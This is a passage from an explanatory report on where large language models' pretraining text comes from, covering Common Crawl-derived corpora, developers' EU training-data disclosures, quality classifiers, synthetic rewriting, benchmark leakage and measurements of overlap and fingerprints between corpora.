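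| Dolma 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Code and mathematics collections from Hugging Face | Olmo 3 |

C4 and RefinedWeb influenced far more models than those listed in their own rows. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) puts C4 at about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. That is small by current standards, but RedPajama and Dolma both contain all of it. A later version of Dolma also added RefinedWeb, along with RedPajama's copies of arXiv and Stack Exchange. RefinedWeb's public release has about 968 million documents and 600 billion tokens. FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two of the most used data sources for recent open models, reuse its filtering steps.

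Corpora that share a pipeline can still differ. FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens and DCLM-Baseline about 4 trillion, and their developers used different text extractors and deduplication methods. Nemotron-CC differs more from the original web text, because language models wrote 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages that also came from Common Crawl.

The Pile combined a new extraction from Common Crawl with 21 other sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. The Pile later went offline, but the models trained on it remain in use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduces its successor, which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text.

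Recent releases mostly extend this family. Nvidia's second version of Nemotron-CC, from 2025, adds eight newer crawls. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) lists FineWeb-2 as a primary source for Apertus v1.5, its open multilingual model. In 2025, Common Crawl began distributing quality and topic labels from GneissWeb, an IBM corpus project, with its own data, so developers can select pages by IBM's standards without running a classifier.

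HPLT 3.0, a European multilingual corpus from 2025, is a partial exception. According to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), its text comes from both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl and covers 2012 to 2024. The Internet Archive is a separate library of pages from the same web, and it may hold some that CCBot never visited.

### What leading developers have disclosed

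There is much less evidence about the best-known commercial models, though there used to be more. In 2020, OpenAI reported that it had filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text for GPT-3 and added books and other sources. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), nearly all later developers have followed this pattern.

Common Crawl says it supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens, but that was its share of the text OpenAI had collected. During training, OpenAI drew more heavily on the smaller sources relative to their size, so only 60% of the tokens the model processed came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl also cites a Mozilla Foundation study (2024), which found that developers had used filtered versions of the archive for at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023.

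Technical reports then became less specific. OpenAI left the construction of its dataset out of the GPT-4 report. DeepSeek named Common Crawl in its first language model paper, but its report on DeepSeek-V3, less than a year later, describes the 14.8 trillion tokens only in general terms. Meta released Llama 3's weights in 2024 without naming the crawl behind its web text, but some of the filtering it disclosed came from the same public recipes. It removed repeated lines with a method similar to CCNet's, and used a measure of repetition from Gopher and a count of obscene words based on C4's.

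European law has since made developers disclose somewhat more. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

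Developers were slow to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of these six companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had published summaries by then, but the tracker listed none from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other leading Chinese developers of open-weight models.

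OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, name Common Crawl. As the table shows, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark, do not name it.

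| Model | Names Common Crawl? | Other sources of training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Own crawler, partners' and other private data, users' interactions, model-written text |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Own crawler, licensed and other private data, consenting users' chats, model-written text, physical texts |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | No | Own crawlers, private data, users' chats, model-written text |
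| Muse Spark | No | Own crawlers, licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, model-written text |

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also name Common Crawl. Two of the leading closed developers are therefore documented users of the archive, but how much of it they use is unknown. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, the template requires developers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of a given type, such as text. Common Crawl could be just above that threshold or supply most of the public text.

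The summaries also lack the detail needed to reconstruct the corpora. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers name Common Crawl without specifying which crawls they used, and that none lists the websites its own crawlers visited. OpenAI says it takes steps to remove sites from public datasets if they have opted out of its own crawler, GPTBot, so its version of Common Crawl is probably smaller than the one other developers download.

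Any use of Common Crawl in Google's current models is an inference. Google created C4, but its Gemini summary describes public datasets only by subject area, such as education, law and research. Either no single public dataset passes the 3% threshold or Google has not filled in the template properly. According to a document from the US government's antitrust case against Google, quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes, the company pretrains Gemini on an in-house collection called the Google Common Corpus. Haynes concludes that most of Google's training data comes from this collection and some from Common Crawl, but the sentence she quotes doesn't give proportions.

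Meta used Common Crawl to train LLaMA in 2023, but there is no public confirmation that it did so for Muse Spark. xAI says in its disclosures for Grok 4.5 that it has its own crawler.

### Whether private data makes corpora more distinct

Companies clearly differ in some of their private data. Only Meta has routine access to all public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI has access to ChatGPT conversations that its competitors normally cannot see. Such data could give models different strengths and blind spots, but no developer has disclosed how much of its corpus comes from these sources.

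An in-house crawl is weaker evidence that a developer's training data differs from others'. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot all visit the public web, although they are separate programs and a website can allow one and block another. The reference sites, software documentation and government pages that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are obvious targets for any crawler. OpenAI says its crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably collected the oldest part.

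Licensed data can also be shared, because rights holders may sell the same material to more than one developer. Reddit made licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. In 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments without permission. If the allegation is true, three competing developers obtained text from the same forum.

Court records show the same overlap for books. In June 2025, the trial judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* wrote in their decisions that both companies had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a large pirate library. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which may be the "acquired physical texts" mentioned in its EU summary.

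## How quality classifiers and other models shape the text

Developers run quality classifiers after rule-based filtering and deduplication. Two classifiers from 2024, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, have influenced many of the open corpora released since, but they select quite different pages from the same crawl.

### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the pages of FineWeb that seemed useful for teaching. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the team had a large language model score a sample of pages and then trained a small model to imitate those scores, because having the large model judge every page would have cost too much.

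The large model was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It scored 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 crawl by adding up points, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints most of the prompt, with small changes. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It gets a third point if it is suitable for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and a fifth if it is outstanding. The team aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages, such as scientific abstracts.

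The small model starts with an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content. A linear formula then turns these numbers into a score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values come from the embedding model, which the team left unchanged. The team fitted the weights w and the constant b to 410,000 of Llama's scores and used the other 50,000 to check the result. The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at separating pages that score at least 3 from the rest. F1 combines the share of the classifier's selections that are correct with the share of qualifying pages it finds. The embedding model can read only 512 tokens at once, so the end of the plumber's 600-word post about bleeding a radiator probably wouldn't affect the post's score.

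FineWeb-Edu contains the pages whose rounded score is at least 3, which total 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of FineWeb. To test the effect, the team trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also raised the proportion of pages about education and history and lowered the proportion about business, entertainment and travel.

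### The DCLM classifier

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a simpler kind of classifier called fastText. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 positive examples from about 200,000 negative ones. The negative examples were random web pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. Some of the positive examples were highly rated posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote for training chatbots. So the positive examples are mostly questions with answers, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, rather than encyclopedia articles or books.

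In effect, fastText learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It averages the weights of those on a page and converts the result into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + average weight))

A page scores well if its wording resembles that of the positive examples. The classifier doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, so a page that says to turn a radiator valve the wrong way would score about as well as one that gives the right direction.

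DCLM-Baseline keeps the 10% of documents that its quality classifier scores highest. Li and colleagues chose the classifier's positive examples and the cut-off by training models and testing them on 22 tasks, with results scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models with 7 billion weights scored 41.0 with this recipe, but only 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7. They also found human judgments of quality to be of limited use for choosing training text, so "quality" in this literature mostly means whatever improves benchmark scores.

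### Different pages from the same crawl

Researchers at Nvidia compared the two classifiers on a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, counted 11.4 million documents that at least one of them rated high:

| Rated high by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

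Only 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected were also among DCLM's selections. That is still about twice the overlap expected by chance, since the DCLM classifier rated about 11% of the text across 13 crawls as high quality.

The two classifiers also favoured different websites. Of the 1,000 domains that each selected most often, 368 were the same. Only FineWeb-Edu's classifier had Britannica, NASA and Wikipedia in its top 20, and only DCLM's had LiveJournal, IMDb and FanFiction.net. WordPress.com came first on both lists, but it hosts many blogs, so the two may have selected different pages from it.

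Two developers can therefore download the same crawl and train on mostly different pages, so different items may be hard for their models. But the two classifiers also reject many of the same pages. Across the 13 crawls, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated about 8% of the text high. If the overlap there was similar to that in the 2021 snapshot, about 83% of the text received a high rating from neither classifier. Subjects covered mainly on those pages will be rare in both corpora.

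### Why developers combine and copy filters

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest training runs. To keep more, Su and colleagues combined three classifiers. They took one from DCLM and trained the other two on the same 460,000 pages that Hugging Face had used, but with scores from Mixtral 8x22B, made by the French company Mistral, and from Nvidia's own Nemotron-4 340B.

Each classifier sorted all documents into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a document's final score was the highest of its three group numbers, so a page reached the top group if any one classifier put it there. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, while each classifier alone rated 9% to 14% that way. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, slightly above the 59.0 for models trained on the selection from FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the 58.4 for those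 trained on the selection from DCLM's.

Hugging Face combined the finished corpora instead. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, trained test models on FineWeb-Edu, on DCLM-Baseline and on mixtures of the two. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
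| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |

The mixture did not score highest on any of these four tests, but it came close to the better corpus on most of them, so the team chose it for SmolLM2. Mixing can also make developers' training data less independent. If one developer uses only FineWeb-Edu and another uses only DCLM-Baseline, they have mostly different web pages, but they would have the same pages if both switched to the mixture.

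Other developers have borrowed the classifiers or the method behind them. IBM made GneissWeb by filtering FineWeb, keeping about two thirds of its tokens (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025, *GneissWeb*). IBM used the DCLM classifier, a new classifier and other filters, including one for readability. Of the new classifier's 200,000 positive examples, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a Mixtral model. The rest were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had scored highly, with a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's.

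The method has also spread to other languages. For CCI3.0-HQ, a Chinese corpus from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct score 145,000 pages with a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. They also tried DCLM's approach, using OpenHermes translated into Chinese. FineWeb-Edu's approach did better on Chinese benchmarks (0.329 against 0.305), but the two were almost equal overall. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German corpus built with the FineWeb-Edu prompt and a Llama model, and *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same five-point scale for Romanian. The developers of these corpora selected pages by nearly the same standard as FineWeb-Edu's, even though the corpora share hardly any text with it.

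### Biases that several filters share

Replacing the model that scores the sample doesn't necessarily remove a filter's biases. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Nvidia's two. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and the mean from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, were rejected in their original form but accepted after rewriting.

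Some of this bias comes from the large models. Human raters who applied FineWeb-Edu's criteria to 100 pages gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked the pages where rewriting made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The three classifiers also use the same embedding model and were trained on the same sample of pages, which could be another source of shared bias.

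In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at Inria, a French research institute, deliberately avoided favouring educational material. They had a Llama model grade 500,000 English and French documents for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness. A language model acting as judge rated their models' writing above that of comparable models, but their models lagged on benchmarks. The filter may not be the main reason they lagged, because in an early test, small models trained on the best tenth of the filtered English text did about as well as those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

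Godey and colleagues also found that the benchmark success of other filters could come from favouring pages that contain test questions. They hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four classifiers rank everything. The DCLM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank benchmark questions highly, while the Gaperon classifier did not favour them much. If test questions have leaked onto the web and a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages by DCLM's ranking, those questions become about 20 times as common in the corpus.

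OLMo 2's training mix, which includes DCLM-Baseline, contained exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of these matches are false positives, because a generic question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in text unrelated to MMLU. But leakage makes it harder to compare models' mistakes. Two models may agree on a test question because both have seen it, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether they would fail together on a new problem.

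In *PROPELLA-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to describe documents by 18 properties, such as reasoning depth, commercial bias and completeness. To check how well a single quality score describes a page, they applied one of these models to 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality levels. Higher levels were better on average, but even the top level included heavy marketing, incomplete pages and text with little information. Nvidia's way of combining classifiers may let more of these pages through, because a page needs only one favourable score to enter the top level.

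The audit has a weakness similar to that of the filters it examines. Its small models were trained on the judgments of larger commercial models, and the team measured their accuracy by agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Idahl and colleagues warn that high agreement could hide errors that all of these models make.

### Web pages rewritten by a model

Models also write some of the training text themselves. Nvidia produced the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, nearly a third of the corpus, with one fairly small model, Mistral NeMo 12B. The model treated pages differently depending on their quality level:

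- It paraphrased low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.
- It rewrote high-quality pages in five ways: as Wikipedia-style text, questions and answers, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion.

If the radiator post were in the top level, Nemotron-CC could include the plumber's original text and five versions rewritten by Mistral NeMo. Models learn less from identical text after training on it about four times, so Su and colleagues wanted to give them the same information in new words. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the high-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the benchmark average from 55.8 to 56.7. In a separate test, rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, though scores on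 a few benchmarks fell slightly.

The researchers did not check whether the rewritten texts were accurate or faithful to the originals. If Mistral NeMo tends to get a certain kind of statement wrong, its rewriting could put the same mistake into the corpus many times, and every developer who uses the corpus would have that mistake in their training data. Synthetic text makes up about 0.5 trillion of the 1.1 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset, a larger share than in the full corpus.

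### Chatbot text in the crawl

Developers can also train on model-written text without meaning to, because people publish chatbots' answers on the web. Li and colleagues used no crawls from after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, to avoid large amounts of such text. FineWeb and Nemotron-CC include crawls up to 2024.

The amount of model-written text on the web is hard to measure. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a commercial AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that models had been writing about half of new articles since late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample contained only articles, so the share for all new pages may be very different. The share in a finished training corpus is probably lower, since developers usually combine many years of crawls and most of the older pages predate chatbots.

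Filters could further raise the share of chatbot-written text. DCLM's classifier learned to give higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4's answers, so a chatbot's explanation of how to bleed a radiator might score better than a plumber's. Chatbots can also easily produce the Wikipedia-style formatting that raises scores on the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature* about its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages in its pretraining corpus contained many answers by OpenAI's models. Its base model may have learned from those models indirectly, although DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added synthetic text at that stage.

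### Training on another developer's model

Distillation between developers is usually cruder than distillation within one company, because an outsider typically gets only a model's finished answers, not its scores for every possible next token. The outsider can still collect many answers and train on them.

Some training on other models' output is open and permitted. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, trained its early Phi models partly on textbook-style material written by GPT models. In other cases, licences restrict how developers can use a model's output. Su and colleagues left FineWeb-Edu's classifier out of their combination of classifiers because it had learned from Llama 3's scores and they were concerned about the licence. They used the same method but had other models score the same pages.

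Developers also accuse rivals of training on their models' output without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that is about 16 billion tokens. This would be less than 0.3% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus but more than a third of the size of its post-training data, and a small amount of text can have a large effect in post-training.

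If several developers copy the same model in this way, their models may learn the same wrong answers, even if their web corpora share few pages.

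## How much the finished corpora overlap and how they differ

Most open corpora come from one archive, but researchers who have compared them directly have usually found far fewer shared pages than the common source would suggest. Some of the differences they found, such as where the line breaks fall, have little to do with what a model learns about the world.

### Near-duplicates across four corpora

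*Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zyphra, an American AI company, merged four collections into a corpus of about 5 trillion tokens. The sources were FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, the Common Crawl part of Dolma, and Zyda-1, an earlier Zyphra corpus that combines RefinedWeb, C4, the Pile and others. The team searched for near-duplicates using MinHash with 8 bands of 16 hashes, which misses about half of the pairs that are 85% similar.

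When the same document turned up in several corpora, the team kept the copy from the corpus it ranked highest and deleted the rest. This removed 13% of the documents and between 11% and 12% of the tokens:

| Corpus, from highest to lowest rank | Trillion tokens before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.85 | 3.35 | 13% |
| Zyda-1 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 11% |
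| Dolma (Common Crawl part) | 1.21 | 0.97 | 20% |

FineWeb-Edu lost no text only because it ranked first. Only FineWeb-Edu ranked above DCLM-Baseline, so DCLM-Baseline's loss is the easiest to interpret. About 13% of its text had a detected near-duplicate in FineWeb-Edu. The overlap with the standard FineWeb-Edu is probably smaller, because the team compared DCLM-Baseline with a larger version that also includes lower-scoring pages, and dropped those pages only afterwards. A low figure fits the earlier finding that the two corpora's quality classifiers select mostly different pages.

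The overlap grows when developers filter both corpora with the same classifier. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose English data included FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, the part of DCLM-Baseline that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates highly. These two selections overlap more than FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the corpora they came from.

Tokpanov and colleagues also found that internal duplicates made up about 80% of DCLM-Baseline and about 80% of FineWeb-Edu. Each corpus therefore has far more internal duplication than overlap with the other. Godey and colleagues similarly eliminated 80% of the text in a different English corpus by removing near-duplicates across 99 crawls. Zyphra kept the internal duplicates in DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu because removing them had little effect on benchmark scores. Some may not have been real duplicates, since the quality classifier often gave supposedly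 matching documents very different scores. But if the 80% figure is roughly right, these corpora contain much less distinct text than one would expect from their token counts.

### How the definition of a match changes the count

*Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Zyphra project, shows how much the similarity threshold matters. It started with seven collections totalling 1.96 trillion tokens. Light filtering and deduplication left 1.53 trillion when documents counted as duplicates at 80% similarity, and 1.30 trillion at 40%. A collection of arXiv papers shrank from 24 billion tokens to 20 billion at the 80% threshold, but to under 5 billion at 40%, where the search began to find papers that another collection contained in a different format.

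Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora using a much stricter test, which counted two documents as the same only if their full text was identical. Some of the overlap was predictable. RedPajama includes all of C4, and half of RedPajama's distinct documents came from it. But C4's documents are short, so by the researchers' token counts C4 is only about 15% as large as RedPajama.

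Other results show how easily exact matching misses shared documents. The English part of mC4, a multilingual successor to C4, came from a larger set of crawls that included C4's. If it contained every C4 document, they would make up about 9% of it, but Elazar and colleagues found exact matches for only 0.04%, which they suspect is due to formatting differences. C4, English mC4 and OSCAR, another Common Crawl corpus, share 6.8 million page addresses but only 12,854 identical texts.

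To measure overlap in other languages, Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined five to seven public sources each for Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 41% to 45% of the tokens, though some of these may have been duplicates within a single source. Of the remaining text, 30% in Arabic, 33% in Turkish and 36% in Hindi came from documents found in at least two sources. The overlap is probably high partly because most of these corpora keep a large share of the available pages, whereas DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu each keep a small selection.

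Alrashed and Orabona suggest using this overlap to choose training data, reasoning that a page is probably good if several teams kept it. An Arabic model trained only on such pages scored 0.161 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single source. If many developers adopt this method, their corpora will become more alike, because each developer will favour text that others already have.

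Corpora that start from separate crawls overlap less. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from 26 crawls of German academic websites that did not come from Common Crawl. For 88% of its German documents, they found no near-duplicates in FineWeb-2, a large collection of PDFs from Common Crawl or a German corpus from mixed sources. Among the web pages, 11% had a possible match in FineWeb-2 by text but only 6% by address, because the same text can appear at several addresses. *Common Corpus*, which draws heavily on sources other than web crawls, also overlaps little with FineWeb. In FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, it overlapped with less than 2% of the pages.

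### What document counts leave out

Suppose one corpus contains the plumber's 600-word post about bleeding a radiator, and another contains the same post followed by 300 words of readers' comments. The two documents are about 67% similar, so Zyphra's MinHash setting for Zyda-2 would match them only about 1% of the time. Yet either corpus would train a model on all of the plumber's advice. Teams avoid such mismatches when they share extracted text, as Ettinger and colleagues did by building Olmo 3's corpus partly from text that the DCLM team had already extracted.

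Pages also change between crawls. If the plumber rewrites half of the post, the versions in a 2019 crawl and a 2024 crawl will look like different documents, even if the instructions are the same. Counting shared web addresses would match these versions but miss a copy of the post on another website.

None of these methods can detect when two plumbers separately write the same advice. Basic facts and popular misconceptions appear on thousands of pages in different words, so two corpora could contain all of them without sharing a single document.

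### Telling corpora apart

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether a classifier could identify which corpus a text came from. If it can, the corpora must differ in some systematic way, which the researchers call a fingerprint.

Researchers trained a small language model with 160 million weights to identify whether a text came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, it was right about 87% of the time. Two machine learning researchers who studied examples from those two corpora and then classified 100 texts averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

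The classifier's accuracy varied widely between pairs of corpora. It was right only 69% of the time for C4 and the Common Crawl part of Dolma, and 75% for FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which have similar pipelines. It distinguished DCLM-Baseline from each of the other six corpora at least 97% of the time. But the tool that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the corpus's documents easy to recognise whatever they are about.

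To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained new classifiers on the results. For some of the tests, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite every text:

| Version of the texts | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten with no instructions about format | 79.5% |
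| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original wording, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Only the number of times each word occurs | 63.5% |

Changing the wording made little difference, but removing the formatting made a large one. Formatting therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what makes each corpus identifiable. Text length may account for some of the rest, since FineWeb's texts still averaged 489 tokens and C4's 371 after the rewriting that removed most formatting.

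Content differs too, mainly between corpora with different kinds of filters. When GPT-4o mini sorted samples into 13 broad subjects, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar proportions of each. FineWeb-Edu had much more science and education, and all the corpora filtered with the help of a trained model had less advertising.

### Fingerprints in text that models generate

Text generated by a model trained on one of these corpora retains features that distinguish that corpus from the others. Mansour and Heckel tested three base models: Falcon-7B, trained on RefinedWeb; DCLM-7B, trained on DCLM-Baseline; and a smaller model trained on FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model a single token and let it continue freely. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right corpus, compared with 89.8% of the original texts.

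Post-training weakened the fingerprint but did not remove it. In a test with only RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, accuracy was 97.4% on text from the base models and 89.1% on text from versions trained to follow instructions.

This method can also roughly estimate the mix of sources in a model's training data. For two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, code and Wikipedia, the classifier assigned generated text to each source in close to the true proportions, though it confused C4 with other text from Common Crawl. Using the method on a commercial model would be harder because an outsider would need access to the base model and a good list of candidate sources.

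Post-training can also make models' outputs harder to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel had seven chatbots answer the same set of prompts, and a small classifier could distinguish most pairs fairly well. But it could not tell DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o, with an error rate of 48.7%, and a much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The two models were easier to tell apart on other sets of prompts, so the researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to the first set. When they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, the larger classifier's accuracy at distinguishing it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%, which shows that such training can have this effect.

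### How well a model predicts text from another corpus

Mansour and Heckel also trained a small model on each of seven corpora, and one on an equal mixture of all seven. Each learned from 3.2 billion tokens. The researchers then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 30 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens. These are some of the results, with a column for each model's training data:

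| Test text | C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Wikipedia articles | 47.3 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
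| Paloma (varied sources) | 55.9 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 42.2 | 66.3 | 41.2 |

On text from each corpus, the model trained on that corpus had the lowest perplexity. The FineWeb and RefinedWeb models did only slightly worse on each other's corpus, but the gap was large on DCLM-Baseline text, where the FineWeb model's perplexity was 53.1 and the DCLM-Baseline model's was 32.3. Much of that gap probably comes from superficial features such as the blank lines, since the mixture model reached 33.4 even though it was trained on less than half a billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

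The models trained on single corpora performed similarly on Wikipedia articles. Their results differed much more on Paloma, a test that includes tweets, code and Reddit posts. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did worst there, presumably because that corpus contains little informal writing. The choice of corpus therefore affects which kinds of text a model predicts well, at least for small models with little training.

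### Different documents with similar content

Evidence that different documents can teach much the same things comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They trained models from scratch on C4, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText, an older and smaller corpus. All four corpora contained nearly all the words in the benchmarks the researchers used, but at different frequencies. To measure how well a corpus matched a benchmark, they calculated:

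mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. The mismatch is low if words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. On all eight benchmarks in the main comparison, the largest models were more accurate when trained on the corpus with the lower mismatch. For example, FineWeb-Edu was best for school science, and C4 was best for some tests about everyday situations.

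Kim and colleagues also drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of the three larger corpora and trained a small model on each sample. Models trained on different samples of the same corpus had nearly the same accuracy, even though two samples of DCLM-Baseline at that size would share very few documents, apart from duplicates within the corpus.

Equal accuracy does not prove that the models fail on the same questions, and word frequencies are a crude measure of content. The words "radiator" and "valve" can be common in a corpus that contains no explanation of which way to turn the valve. But the result shows why low document overlap is weak evidence of independence. A classifier's success is also weak evidence of independence, because it may depend on line breaks.

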